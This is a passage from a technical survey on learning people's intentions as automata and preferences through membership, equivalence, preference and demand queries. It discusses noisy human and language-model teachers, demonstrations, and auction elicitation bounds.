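membership queries. Here ρ is the number of events needed to reach the state that is hardest to reach, and *m* is again the length of the longest counterexample. The second term is the extra cost of noise. The number of continuations *s* grows as log(1/α)/γ², where γ is the margin between the noise floor and the rate at which answers for different states differ.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the bound is of the same order as for L\* by treating *s* as a constant, which is reasonable only if γ does not shrink as automata grow. With an accurate noise estimate, γ is (1 − 2η)² times the share of continuations that separate the two states, so if that share is ten times smaller, a hundred times as many continuations are needed. In the secret-code example, only one continuation separates a partly entered code from a failed one. Without a counterexample, a statistical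 test would be very unlikely to distinguish such a rare exception from an error.

The guarantee also needs a perfect equivalence oracle, which approves only correct hypotheses and returns only genuine counterexamples. With such an oracle, a learner could identify the automaton without any membership queries by proposing every possible automaton in turn, as Angluin and Slonim point out for their model. The final answer is therefore certain because of the oracle, while membership queries, even unreliable ones, shorten the search.

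Chen and colleagues tested a weaker oracle that failed to detect a wrong hypothesis with a probability of up to 10%. CAPAL still found the right automaton in roughly 80% to 95% of runs. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when CAPAL accepted a hypothesis only after four checks had found no error, since the probability that four independent checks all miss an error is at most 1 in 10,000.

People's checks are unlikely to be that good. In the experiments on checking rules, participants approved faulty rules more often than not. Even if a person missed only half of all faulty hypotheses and each check were independent, all four checks would miss one faulty hypothesis in 16, and a learner that proposed nine wrong hypotheses would have all nine corrected only 56% of the time. The checks are also unlikely to be that independent, because someone who overlooks the second pickup in one check may well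 overlook it in all four.

### Language models as teachers

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to answer membership queries about automata with 2 to 50 states. They gave the model a description of each rule in ordinary language. The table shows how often its answers were wrong and how often three learners found exactly the right automaton.

| How the model answered | Wrong answers | L\* | LearnAnyway | CAPAL |
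|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6% | 7% | 11% | 25% |
| After reasoning step by step | 6.8% | 39% | 50% | 57% |
| With reasoning and a second check | 4.4% | 43% | 71% | 68% |
| With reasoning and similar examples | 4.7% | 54% | 71% | 82% |
| By writing a program that judged every history | 1.3% | 68% | 79% | 93% |

Better answers helped every learner, and the prompt mattered at least as much as the algorithm. CAPAL usually did best, but LearnAnyway was slightly ahead when the model checked its reasoning. The paper describes a collection of 200 automata, but every success rate is a multiple of 1/28, which suggests that only 28 were tested. LearnAnyway's lead may therefore be a single automaton.

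With direct answers, CAPAL's success rate is 25%, far below what its theorem might suggest. One possible reason is that Hoeffding's inequality requires errors on different histories to be independent, but a model that misunderstands part of a rule makes related errors. The same can happen with a program, which applies any misunderstanding to every history.

Long counterexamples cause further errors because they lead the learner to ask about longer histories. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with LearnAnyway on one simple automaton and warn that the number of wrong answers can grow faster than the length of the counterexamples. In a separate test with artificial errors, CAPAL needed fewer membership queries than LearnAnyway as the error rate rose. But at error rates above about 18%, a learner that used labelled examples and no membership queries could be more efficient than either.

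In these experiments, the model only had to apply a written rule, so the error rates measure how well it followed instructions. A model that had to guess what an owner would want could make more errors or different ones.

### Which errors people make

An owner's occasional slips fit the independent model best, but only if the owner has forgotten the earlier answer when asked again. Someone who remembers answering "no" to *pdd* may repeat it to be consistent. Repeating questions also tires the owner further. If the error rate rises from 10% to 30% during a long session, the repetitions needed per question rise from 24 to 96.

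Fatigue probably matters most for long histories. A person who misreads one event in a hundred has a 63% chance of misreading at least one event in a history of 100, compared with 3% in a history of three. Not every misreading changes the verdict, but the higher risk in long histories is another reason to prefer learners such as TTT that keep continuations short.

A misremembered rule is harder to deal with. If the owner wrongly believes that a delivery with empty hands is forbidden, perhaps because an earlier robot had that restriction, the answers fit a different three-state automaton perfectly. Repetition, comparison of continuations and CAPAL's same-state test would not detect the mistake, because the answers contain no contradictions. Only outside evidence could reveal it, for example a record of the owner accepting such a delivery.

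People are also inconsistent about borderline cases. Angluin and colleagues describe Lang and Baum's attempt to teach a neural network to recognise handwritten digits. The learner often asked about blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7, and the attempt failed because people answered so inconsistently. Angluin and colleagues give no error rate, but they cite psychological research showing that people are typically inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. People may be just as inconsistent when a robot asks about strange sequences of pickups and deliveries, and "I don't know" would often be the most accurate answer.

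The closest figures for histories come from surveys by Greenman and colleagues, where students and researchers who knew LTLf misjudged 2% to 8% of single histories. They applied a written formula and answered each question once, so the figures do not measure how often people contradict themselves about their own wishes. But even 2% is eight times the error rate at which the algorithm tested by Ye and colleagues stopped filtering out random errors.

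An intention can also change while the learner is asking about it. Suppose the owner first wants the robot to carry one item at a time, and so rejects *ppd*. The owner then buys a larger basket, which the robot empties with a single delivery, and no longer minds a second pickup. The owner therefore accepts *ppdd* when the learner asks about it. The two answers suggest that two pickups require two deliveries, a rule the owner never held.

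The Reviser's option of keeping the most recent answer is meant for such changes and does not need anyone to announce them. However, Ferreira and colleagues did not test it on a changing target. It also cannot correct an outdated answer until a new one contradicts it. The answers to *ppd* and *ppdd* do not contradict each other, so the learner would have to ask about *ppd* again. If the owner then accepted it, the learner would still not know whether the owner had changed their mind or made a mistake the first time.

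## Learning from comparisons, demonstrations and descriptions

The learners described so far ask for verdicts on single histories or on whole rules. People can also say which of two histories they prefer, demonstrate a task or describe it. In principle, these answers can convey more than a verdict. In the worst case, a yes-or-no answer leaves at least half of the candidate intentions possible, while a comparison with three answers ("better", "worse" and "equally good") can leave as few as a third. A demonstration of ten events from an alphabet of three is one of 59,049 possible histories, so it could rule out far more candidates. How much the learner can conclude from an answer depends on what it may assume about why the person gave it.

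### Comparisons instead of verdicts

In *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri present REMAP, a version of L\* that replaces membership queries with preference queries. The learner shows the person two histories, and the person says which is better or that they are equally good. REMAP learns a Moore machine, an automaton that gives each state one of *v* ordered values, such as "safe", "risky" and "dangerous". A DFA is a Moore machine with *v* = 2.

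A comparison shows how two values relate but not what they are. REMAP therefore fills its table with unknowns:

1. It gives each new history an unknown value and asks enough comparisons to sort the history among those already in the table.
2. It merges the unknowns of histories that the person calls equally good. At most *v* different unknowns remain.
3. It checks whether the table is closed and consistent, as L\* does. For this, it only needs to know which entries are equal.
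4. A constraint solver assigns values that fit all the comparisons, and REMAP makes an equivalence query. If the hypothesis is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample together with its correct value.

In the delivery example, the owner finds the empty history, *d* and *o* equally good, and *p* worse. REMAP therefore has two unknowns, *x* and *y*, with *x* greater than *y*. The owner then says that *pd* is as good as the empty history, while *pp* and *po* are as bad as *p*. This gives the same table that L\* builds from seven verdicts, with *x* for "yes" and *y* for "no". Because there are only two values and *x* is higher, the learner can work out all seven verdicts without asking for any. Six comparisons are enough, because the learner can compare each of the other six histories with the empty one.

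Comparisons cannot distinguish an owner who accepts everything from one who accepts nothing, since both find all histories equally good. REMAP needs a counterexample to settle such cases. Each failed hypothesis yields either a missing state or the value of another unknown, so REMAP makes at most *n* + *v* − 1 equivalence queries. For a DFA, the bound is *n* + 1, one more than for L\*.

The number of preference queries is O(*mn*² ln(*mn*²)) if the alphabet and the number of values are fixed. The logarithm comes from sorting. REMAP stores every prefix of each counterexample, as the original L\* does, so its table can become large. With ten states, three events, two values and counterexamples of length 100, the table could contain up to 44,400 histories.

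Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP with simulated teachers on 14 tasks from two simulated worlds. With exact equivalence queries, REMAP always found the right automaton, as their theorem guarantees. For a table of *N* histories, it needed about 0.21 *N* ln *N* comparisons, whereas L\* would need *N* membership queries. On this trend, 1,000 histories take about 1,460 comparisons and 10,000 take about 19,500. When random histories replaced the equivalence queries, the share of correct results approached 100% as the number of histories per check increased.

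These results assume that the teacher never contradicts an earlier comparison and that every preference reflects a difference in value. An owner who accepts both *pd* and *pood* but prefers the quicker delivery would break the second assumption. If the owner always preferred the quicker of two acceptable histories, there would be infinitely many values, which no finite automaton could represent.

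### Preferences among acceptable histories

A weaker assumption allows for such an owner. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, require only that the person never likes an unacceptable history as much as an acceptable one. Let φ(*x*) be 1 if history *x* is acceptable and 0 if not, and let *x* ⪯ *y* mean that the person likes *y* at least as much as *x*. The preferences are membership-respecting if

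*x* ⪯ *y* implies φ(*x*) ≤ φ(*y*).

The person may also answer that two histories are incomparable.

Under this assumption, each comparison provides less information. Each of the two histories can be acceptable or unacceptable, which gives four possible combinations. A preference for one history rules out only the combination in which that history is unacceptable and the other is acceptable. "Equally good" rules out two combinations, and "incomparable" rules out none.

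Suppose the learner knows that *pd* is acceptable and *p* is not, and wants to find out whether *ppd* is acceptable. It is unacceptable if the owner likes it no better than *p*, and acceptable if the owner likes it at least as much as *pd*. But the owner may well rank it between *p* and *pd*, because the robot broke a rule but at least finished empty-handed, and then neither comparison tells the learner whether *ppd* is acceptable.

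Comparisons alone, however many, cannot show where the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable histories lies, because any preferences are compatible with accepting every history. A learner that has ranked 100 histories from best to worst can find the boundary by binary search, with at most seven membership queries instead of 100. However, ranking 100 histories without ties takes at least 525 comparisons in the worst case.

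### Choosing between a verdict and a comparison

The learner of Shah and colleagues mixes the two kinds of question according to how much each costs the person. For DFAs, it chooses each question as follows:

1. A constraint solver finds two automata that fit all the answers so far, and a few histories that tell them apart.
2. From these histories, the learner picks one membership query and one comparison. Each is the query of its kind that would leave the fewest candidates in the worst case.
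3. It gives both queries a score, which is the share of candidates the query would leave multiplied by its relative cost. Lower scores are better.
4. Two scoring rules compete. One assumes the least helpful answer, ignoring "incomparable", and the other uses the average result of earlier queries of the same kind. The learner gradually relies more on the rule that has worked better.

The second scoring rule matters when someone often answers "incomparable". The average result of comparisons then gets worse, and the learner switches to membership queries.

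Shah and colleagues tested this on the recharging robot. The robot already knew to avoid lava and reach a charger, and it had to learn the rule about drying off. A simulated teacher answered "incomparable" about one time in ten. As the penalty for membership queries rose, the learner asked about two extra comparisons for each membership query it avoided. When that penalty was four times the penalty for a comparison, the learner needed fewer membership queries than L\* with a discrimination tree, which used 11, but more questions in total.

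The saving depends heavily on the rule. The Tomita languages are seven sets of sequences of zeros and ones that researchers often use as a benchmark. The table shows averages over 20 runs in which one membership query counted as much as eight comparisons. The last column gives the number of comparisons made per membership query saved.

| Language | Membership queries without comparisons | Membership queries with comparisons | Comparisons | Comparisons per membership query saved |
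|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 12.1 |

At this rate, comparisons are worthwhile only if the value in the last column is below eight. For languages 4 and 7, it would have been better to ask only membership queries. The simulated teacher was also unusually informative. For instance, when comparing two unacceptable sequences, it ranked higher the one that took longer to reach a point where no continuation could make it acceptable.

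Comparisons can also expose mistakes. A person who prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A* must have made an error, as must someone who prefers an unacceptable history to an acceptable one. The learner finds a set of conflicting answers and drops them, which may discard some correct ones. In the experiments, it needed more queries as the error rate rose.

The argument for using comparisons is that people find them easier and make fewer mistakes. Some of the research Shah and colleagues cite for this compares relative judgements with rating scales, for example in assessing medical images. It is less clear that people are better at comparing two histories than at judging whether a single history is acceptable. Neither this learner nor REMAP has been tested with human teachers.

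### Correcting a whole ranking

Someone who sees a complete ranking can correct it by pointing out two items in the wrong order. Alon, Moran and Moran (2026), in *Sorting from Counterexamples*, study a learner that proposes a ranking of *N* items in each round and receives either confirmation or one misordered pair. Their example is a list of restaurants, but the items could also be histories. Up to *q* of the corrections may be false, and the learner doesn't know *q*. They prove that the best possible learner needs

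Θ(*N* log *N* + *Nq*)

rounds in the worst case.

If all corrections are true, the natural method is to apply Angluin's majority vote to each pair of items. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and 22 rounds would be enough.

However, the majority's choices may not form a ranking. Suppose three rankings remain: *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; and *c*, *a*, *b*. Two of the three put *a* before *b*, two put *b* before *c*, and two put *c* before *a*. These majority choices form a Condorcet cycle, which the learner cannot present as a list.

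Alon and colleagues get around this with geometry. They take a cube with one dimension per item, so that sorting a point's *N* coordinates gives a ranking. All rankings occupy equal shares of the cube. Each correction makes a flat cut through the cube and removes everything on one side. The learner always proposes the ranking at the centre of gravity of what is left. By a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, any flat cut through the centre of gravity leaves at least 1/*e* of the volume, about 37%, on each side. Every true correction therefore eliminates at least 37% of the remaining rankings, and ten items need at most 33 rounds. This holds whichever misordered pair the person picks, so the result doesn't depend on an assumption such as symmetry.

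False corrections require many more queries because the corrections can then form a Condorcet cycle. If the *N* items are arranged in a circle and each must come before the next, no ranking can satisfy all *N* requirements. Every proposed ranking therefore violates at least one, and an adversary can return that pair as a correction.

Cutting the circle at one place gives one of *N* rankings, each of which violates only the requirement at its own cut. A correction at that cut is therefore false if that ranking is the true one, but true if any of the other *N* − 1 is. A ranking remains possible until more than *q* corrections contradict it, so eliminating all but one takes at least (*N* − 1)(*q* + 1) corrections. For ten items, allowing one more false correction adds nine rounds to this lower bound.

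The adversary would lose this advantage if the learner could propose the circle itself, because any correction would then be true for only one of these rankings and be evidence against all the others. With such proposals, O(*N* log *N* + *q*) rounds are enough, so a false correction adds only a constant number of rounds. But a person who asked for a ranked list could not use a circular one.

Learning also takes fewer rounds if the ranking depends on a few known features. If a person ranks histories by a weighted sum of *D* features, such as duration and noise, O(*D*² log *N* + *Dq*) rounds are enough. With three features and a thousand histories, a false correction adds on the order of three rounds instead of a thousand. The learned weights can also rank histories that were not on the list, unlike a ranking of individual items.

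### Why demonstrations alone are not enough

Demonstrations show only acceptable histories, at least when the person makes no mistakes. Gavran (2022) points out in *Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot Systems, Powered by Formal Methods* that a formula that accepts everything fits any such set of examples. The matching automaton has one state, so a learner that looks for the smallest automaton would always choose it. A rule that accepts only the demonstrated histories fits just as well.

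Every history in which the delivery robot carries one item at a time also satisfies the looser rule that each pickup is later followed by a delivery, so no number of demonstrations of the stricter rule can eliminate the looser one. If the owner wanted the looser rule, a single demonstration of *ppd* would eliminate the stricter one. A learner can therefore start with strict rules and relax them when a demonstration breaks them, but it may then forbid behaviour that the owner would accept but never happened to demonstrate.

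*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) combines this approach with questions. The robot assigns probabilities to temporal-logic formulas made up of separate requirements: things that must always hold, things that must eventually happen, and orders in which they must happen. If two formulas fit a demonstration, the demonstration doubles the probability of the one with an extra requirement relative to the other.

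This rule makes coincidences look like requirements. If someone lays the fork before the knife in five demonstrations out of habit, the odds of a "fork first" requirement rise by a factor of 2⁵ = 32.

To correct such errors, the robot performs the task in a way that it considers about as likely to be acceptable as not, and asks the person whether it is acceptable. For example, the robot may be unsure whether the plate must be on the table before the bowl is laid. Laying the plate and then the bowl would be acceptable with or without this rule, so the robot lays only the bowl. If the person accepts this, the rule becomes very unlikely.

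In simulations, the robot received two demonstrations and then one to six more examples. These were either further demonstrations, verdicts on random behaviour or verdicts on the behaviour it was least sure about. Ankit Shah and colleagues ran each setting 200 times and measured how many requirements the learned and true formulas shared, as a proportion of all the requirements in either. Verdicts on the behaviour the robot was least sure about produced the most accurate formulas, and their advantage grew with the number of examples. With demonstrations alone, the robot was about as confident but more often wrong.

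They then had 27 people teach a real robot to set a table, using two demonstrations and three verdicts each. In the first task, all five objects had to go on the table, some in a fixed order. In the second, the dinner plate and bowl were required, the knife and fork were optional, and the small plate was forbidden.

| Task | Participants | True formula rated most likely | One requirement off | Median overlap with the true formula |
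|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five objects | 21 | 14 | 4 | 0.87 |
| Some objects optional | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.78 |

The robot set the table correctly in every test afterwards, even for the 11 participants for whom its most likely formula was wrong. It plans by trying to satisfy many of the formulas it considers possible, so an unnecessary requirement rarely leads to a wrong table. In the second task, a robot that wrongly believed the fork was forbidden would still pass. The tests therefore show that the robot could do the task, but they are weak evidence that it had identified the intention.

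Three verdicts can distinguish at most eight possibilities, so most of the information must have come from the demonstrations and the limited form of the formulas. The study had no group that gave only demonstrations, so the evidence that asking for verdicts helps comes from the simulations.

### A description and a language model

A written description can replace many of the questions a learner would otherwise ask the person. In L\*LM, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give the description to a language model, which answers membership queries with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The learner finds two small automata that fit the labelled examples so far and asks about a history that one accepts and the other rejects. If the answer is "unsure", the learner asks about something else.

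Descriptions are often incomplete. In the main experiment, the recharging robot again moved on a grid, and some versions of the description left out the rule about drying off. Two demonstrations contained a clue to this rule. In one, wind pushed the robot into water, and it then visited a drying tile on its way to the charger. This detour would be surprising if the robot only had to avoid lava and recharge, since a more direct route was available. The system therefore adds the direct route to its examples as probably unacceptable.

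More precisely, it looks for an automaton *D* with a low value of

−log Pr(demonstrations | *D*) + λ · size(*D*).

The first term is small if a robot trying to satisfy *D* would likely behave as in the demonstrations. The second penalises complicated rules, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each round of this search proposes new examples, and the language model then answers up to 32 more queries.

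Both sources were necessary. Without queries to the language model, the search never found an automaton that scored as well as the true one within the allowed number of rounds. With them, many runs found the true automaton, and others found rules almost indistinguishable from it on that grid. But even when the description included every rule, the system needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations.

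Allowing "unsure" improved the results, especially when L\* chose the questions. L\* asks many questions just to fill in transitions, and each is another chance for the model to make a mistake that adds a false state. L\* also cannot skip a question, so the experiment treated "unsure" as "no". Asking only about histories that separate two small automata worked at least as well as L\* in every setting.

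Having the language model write a program to judge histories did not help in this experiment, although it worked best in the tests by Chen and colleagues, where the descriptions had no gaps.

In a separate test on the Tomita languages, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo each answered 30 queries per language. Error rates ranged from 3% to 100%, with a median of 33%, and the "unsure" option reduced them by at most ten percentage points. Current models are much more capable and would probably apply a stated rule more reliably. But even a better model can only guess at a rule that the description leaves out. It might use common sense to infer that a wet robot should dry off before recharging, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn that common sense could mislead when the person's rules are unusual.

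Even a complete description can be ambiguous. In the first version of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' paper, the prompt included the rule that if the robot visits water, it must visit a drying tile before the charger. Read literally, this rule forbids recharging first and getting wet later, which the intended automaton allows. In a published sample, the model accepted this order of events, but its reasoning mentioned only the rule about reaching a charger.

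### One demonstration, one sentence and a few questions

LTLTalk, a system that Gavran describes, combines all three sources. The user gives a simulated robot a command such as "take one red item from 7,4". If the system doesn't understand it, the user demonstrates the task once. The system then works out the meaning in three steps:

1. **It infers negative examples.** It assumes that the user would have stopped earlier if that had been enough, so it labels every shorter version of the demonstration as unacceptable. If the user picked up two items, it also assumes that one would not have been enough.
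2. **It lists candidate formulas.** A solver looks for formulas that fit these examples, and prefers short ones that share words with the command.
3. **It asks about differences.** The system creates a new situation in which two candidates disagree, shows the robot's behaviour and asks whether it matches the command.

In Gavran's example, four candidates remained after the second step: take one red item, take any one item, take every red item, or cross a wet tile before taking every red item. The system first showed the robot taking a green item, which the user rejected. It then showed the robot taking one of two red items without crossing a wet tile, which the user accepted. These two answers left only the intended meaning, "take one red item".

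Gavran reports that most of the common tasks he tested needed one demonstration, fewer than four interactions and less than 20 seconds. Unlike Roy and Huang's learner, LTLTalk can also change the robot's world, so it can distinguish rules that are equivalent in the original one. For example, the first world may contain only red items, while the next includes a green item.

The assumption about shorter versions suits one-off tasks, which are the only kind LTLTalk handles. It would fail for the delivery robot, because the owner accepts the empty history but any demonstration of a delivery would make the system label that history unacceptable. The questions also cannot help if the right formula is missing from the list of candidates, whose length the designer limits in advance.

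Once LTLTalk has learned a command, it adds a general version to its grammar. After the example above, it could also carry out "take every triangle item from 4,0" without a new demonstration or any questions. The number of questions per intention can therefore fall as people use the system. However, it may misinterpret a new command and act on it without asking.

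## What the bounds imply for eliciting preferences for AI systems

One could argue from the bounds that an AI system cannot learn what people want by asking them, because identifying an intention with *n* states takes on the order of *kn*² answers.

Even if every assumption behind the bound were true, eliciting a rule through questions would be impractical only for a large number of states *n* or events *k*. A person could answer the few dozen questions needed for a four-state rule in minutes. For 20 states and 32 events, the lower bound is 2,790 answers, which would take nearly eight hours at ten seconds each. That is long for one instruction, but feasible.

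The argument also relies on six assumptions:

1. The person has a fixed intention before the questions start.
2. The intention only divides histories into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and the learner knows every event that matters.
3. The learner knows nothing about the form of the intention.
4. The learner has to identify the intention exactly.
5. The intention is among the hardest of its size.
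6. The person can judge any history, including ones they have never imagined.

All six assumptions often fail in practice, and only some of the failures make learning easier. The learner can need far fewer questions if it knows the form of the intention, settles for a good decision or faces an easy case. Learning usually becomes harder than the bound suggests if people change their minds, have preferences that are a matter of degree or cannot judge what they are shown.

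### Intentions that change during questioning

People who see the consequences of their rules may revise them. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, asked people to draw traffic rules for robots on a map of an industrial facility, such as one-way roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. Participants then chose between pairs of paths, some of which broke rules to save time. Within 20 choices, nearly everyone had accepted alternatives to the path that followed their rules strictly, and the robots' performance had improved by 14% on average. Participants' rules also became more similar to one another. A learner that had identified the original rules exactly would have learned rules that most of these people were willing to relax.

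Wilde and colleagues assume that each person gives every rule a fixed weight, which is the time saving that would justify breaking it. On this assumption, the rules people drew were a poor description of an intention that never changed. But seeing the alternatives may instead have changed what people wanted, and their choices alone do not show which account is right.

The lower bound holds whether or not people change their minds. Someone who never does is a special case of someone who might, so a learner that has to handle both needs at least as many questions in the worst case. It is less clear what would count as success, because a person who would end up with different rules after seeing the same paths in a different order has no single intention for the learner to find.

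### Degrees of preference and unlisted events

Yes-or-no verdicts don't show how much someone cares. Researchers have studied degrees of preference in combinatorial auctions, where people bid on bundles of items because, for example, a left shoe is worth little without the right one. The auctioneer tries to divide the items to maximize their total value to the bidders. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) points out that asking a bidder what a bundle is worth is a membership query with a number as its answer.

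Preferences can be much harder to learn when the answers are numbers instead of yes or no. In one example, the items are worth $1, $2, $4 and so on, and a bundle is worth the sum of its items, except that each bidder has one secret bundle worth 50 cents extra. With ten items, finding the best division between two bidders can take 1,023 questions, because the auctioneer has to find a secret bundle. If each bidder instead had a threshold and said only whether a bundle reached it, eleven questions would reveal a bidder's threshold. But the 1,023 questions gain at most $1, since every division is worth at least $1,023 and the best is worth at most $1,024.

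Fewer questions are needed when people distinguish only a few levels of value. Blum and colleagues prove that if *q* questions are enough for the corresponding yes-or-no preferences, then 2 + 4(*q* + 2)*v*² questions are enough when each bidder uses fewer than *v* different values.

An event missing from the alphabet, such as the broken vase, is a different problem, because no question about the listed events can reveal it. A related problem is that most elicitation methods assume a predefined list of features, but people may care about features they define themselves. One person's idea of a quiet street, for example, may differ from another's. A method from researchers at the University of Toronto, including Viappiani, learns the person's definition, but only in enough detail to make a good decision.

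Answers in ordinary language can help with both problems. An owner who says "and mind the vase" adds an event to the alphabet and conveys more than a yes or no. Lower bounds on the number of yes-or-no answers do not apply to a learner that receives such replies. But the owner still has to think of the vase, or the learner has to ask about it.

### Prior knowledge and rare exceptions

A learner usually knows something about the form of an intention. If it knows that a person wants some subset of ten chores done, it can ask ten questions instead of learning 1,024 states. Roy and Huang's learner needed about 16 questions for short temporal-logic formulas. A language model also starts with a lot of information about what people commonly want.

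This knowledge helps much less with a rare exception that could be anywhere. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an owner accepts all 1,024 sequences of ten presses on two buttons, and a 10% chance that the owner forbids exactly one, which is equally likely to be any of them. If the owner is asked about 100 different sequences and accepts them all, the chance that a forbidden sequence exists is still 9.1%.

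If the learner had reason to think one sequence accounted for half of the original risk, a single question about it would reduce the risk to 5.3%. Knowing what people tend to object to therefore makes common objections easy to check, but an objection peculiar to one person remains hard to rule out, however well the learner understands people in general.

### Learning enough to decide

An AI system can often make a good decision without a complete description of what someone wants. A robot with one delivery to make can ask whether *pod* is acceptable, and if the answer is yes, it doesn't need to know about *ppd*. It needs a general rule only if it has to handle new situations without asking.

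Blum and colleagues give examples in which finding the best allocation takes far fewer questions than learning the bidders' preferences in full. Suppose that a collector would pay $100 for a complete set of 20 items but no more than $50 for a set with any item missing, and that the only other bidder would pay at most $50 for everything. The auctioneer should give the whole set to the collector. If extra items never make a bundle worth less, the auctioneer can establish this with 22 questions: one about the complete set, 20 about the sets with one item missing, and one to the other bidder. The auctioneer never learns what the collector would pay for most of the million or so possible bundles.

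In another example, a bidder accepts every bundle of at least a certain size, apart from one secret bundle of exactly that size. With 16 items, learning these preferences exactly takes at least 11,440 questions in the worst case, because the learner has to find the secret bundle. Dividing the items between two such bidders takes only eight questions, because the auctioneer doesn't need to find the secret bundles. The auctioneer finds out what size the first bidder needs and identifies two acceptable bundles of that size. It then asks whether the second bidder would accept the items left over from the first bundle, and if not, it gives the first bidder the other bundle.

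Finding the best option can take a very large number of questions when that option is a rare case. Suppose 400 items are arranged in a 20-by-20 grid, and one bidder wants any complete row while another wants any complete column. These wishes conflict because every row shares an item with every column. But each bidder would also be satisfied with one secret bundle, and the two secret bundles together contain every item exactly once. Blum and colleagues prove that finding this division takes more than 500,000 questions on average.

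A rare forbidden action is less of a problem than a rare opportunity for a robot that asks before acting. The robot can avoid the forbidden action without ever identifying it by following only plans that the person has approved, but it must ask about every new plan.

Questions also take time and effort. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* argues that a system can safely ignore information when obtaining it takes more time and effort than the improvement in the decision is worth. It describes an earlier method by Chajewska, Koller and Parr, which always asks the single question with the greatest expected benefit. Such a method depends on the system's estimates, so it may never ask about an objection if the system wrongly estimates its probability as close to zero.

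Braverman and colleagues include a similar idea in their version of equivalence queries, where users may accept a hypothesis that is good enough for them, even if not exactly right.

### Ordinary intentions and unusual plans

Most intentions are probably easier to learn than the artificial machines used to prove the lower bounds. Results on auctions suggest a similar gap between the worst case and practice. Blum and colleagues cite a proof by Nisan and Segal for preferences that are unrestricted except that extra items never reduce a bundle's value. In that setting, even an approximately optimal division can require an exponential amount of communication, whatever questions the auctioneer asks. Blum and colleagues also cite experiments by Hudson and Sandholm in which elicitation needed substantially less information than bids on every bundle.

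Average cases may therefore be a fair guide to how many questions it takes to learn an intention. They are little help in estimating the harm a remaining error could do, because a robot that plans with the learned rule may exploit a rare mistake on every trip.

### Histories that people cannot judge

The basic bounds assume that the person answers every question, but people often don't know the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) analysed questions that two language models asked about incomplete reports of software faults. They considered a question answerable if the original report contained the missing information. Answerable questions tended to be about behaviour that a user could observe. Many of the others were about internal details that a typical user would not know.

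An unanswered question rules out no candidate rule, so the lower bounds still hold, but the upper bounds may not. A learner could ask only about familiar histories, but then it could not distinguish rules that differ only on unfamiliar ones.

The delivery robot's owner can easily judge a second pickup. But someone deciding what an AI system should do in a situation nobody has faced may not yet have a view for the learner to discover. They may have to form one on the spot, and their answer may depend on how the system describes the situation.

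### A whole-hypothesis check that people can answer

Blum and colleagues call equivalence queries "quite unnatural" in preference elicitation. Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, found that a more natural question, the demand query, serves the same purpose. In a demand query, the auctioneer quotes a price for every bundle and proposes one of them. The bidder either agrees that it is the best choice at those prices or names a better one.

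Suppose the auctioneer believes that Ann values a lamp at $30 and the lamp and a table together at $50, and that Ben values the table at $25. On these figures, Ann should get the lamp and Ben the table, for a total value of $55. The auctioneer offers Ann the lamp for $20 or both items for $40. If its estimates are right, either purchase would leave her $10 better off. The auctioneer proposes the lamp, but Ann would rather have both.

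At least one of the two estimates for Ann must therefore be wrong. The auctioneer asks what each bundle is worth to her and learns that the pair is worth $70. This value is a counterexample to the auctioneer's hypothesis, and the learning algorithm can use it like any other.

Now suppose the pair is really worth $45 to Ann. The hypothesis is still wrong, but she accepts the lamp, because buying both would leave her only $5 better off. If Ben also accepts the table at his price, the auction can end without correcting the error. Giving both items to Ann would be worth only $45, so the error makes no difference to the decision.

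Lahaie and Parkes prove that this method works in general. If every bidder accepts, no other division has a higher total value. If a bidder refuses, asking how much they value the proposed bundle and the one they prefer produces a counterexample. Any learner that needs polynomially many membership and equivalence queries therefore yields a method for dividing items with polynomially many value and demand queries. For a bidder who wants one of ten particular bundles from 20 items, the learner needs at most 200 membership queries and eleven equivalence queries.

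The prices can convey the auctioneer's whole hypothesis, but Ann only has to say what she would buy, without checking the hypothesis. Her "yes" confirms one decision. Choosing among a million bundles could still be difficult, and Lahaie and Parkes left implementing and testing the method to future work. Pricing each item separately would shorten the list, but Blum and colleagues prove that the row-and-column problem would still take exponentially many questions.

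*Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) uses a person's ordinary behaviour to check what has been learned about their preferences. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records which options someone prefers and what those preferences depend on. In the paper's example, Susan's household robot chooses her clothes for evening events. She prefers a black jacket and black trousers to white ones. She wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match, and a white shirt otherwise.

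The robot chooses the clean outfit that its current network ranks highest. Susan is always in a hurry, so if she dislikes the outfit, she changes one item and leaves. One evening, the robot chooses a white shirt with a black jacket and black trousers, and she changes to a red shirt. On another evening, the black trousers are dirty. The robot chooses a red shirt with a black jacket and white trousers, and she changes to a white shirt. Her choice of shirt must therefore depend on something else. The next morning, the robot asks her to compare two pairs of outfits and learns that the colour of the trousers matters.

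Koriche and Zanuttini prove that the number of corrections never exceeds the size of the network, meaning its rules plus its dependencies. Susan's network has six rules and two dependencies, so she makes at most eight corrections. The robot also asks at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ questions for each dependency, where n is the number of attributes. With six kinds of clothing, that is at most six questions in total. With a thousand attributes and the same two dependencies, it would be only 20.

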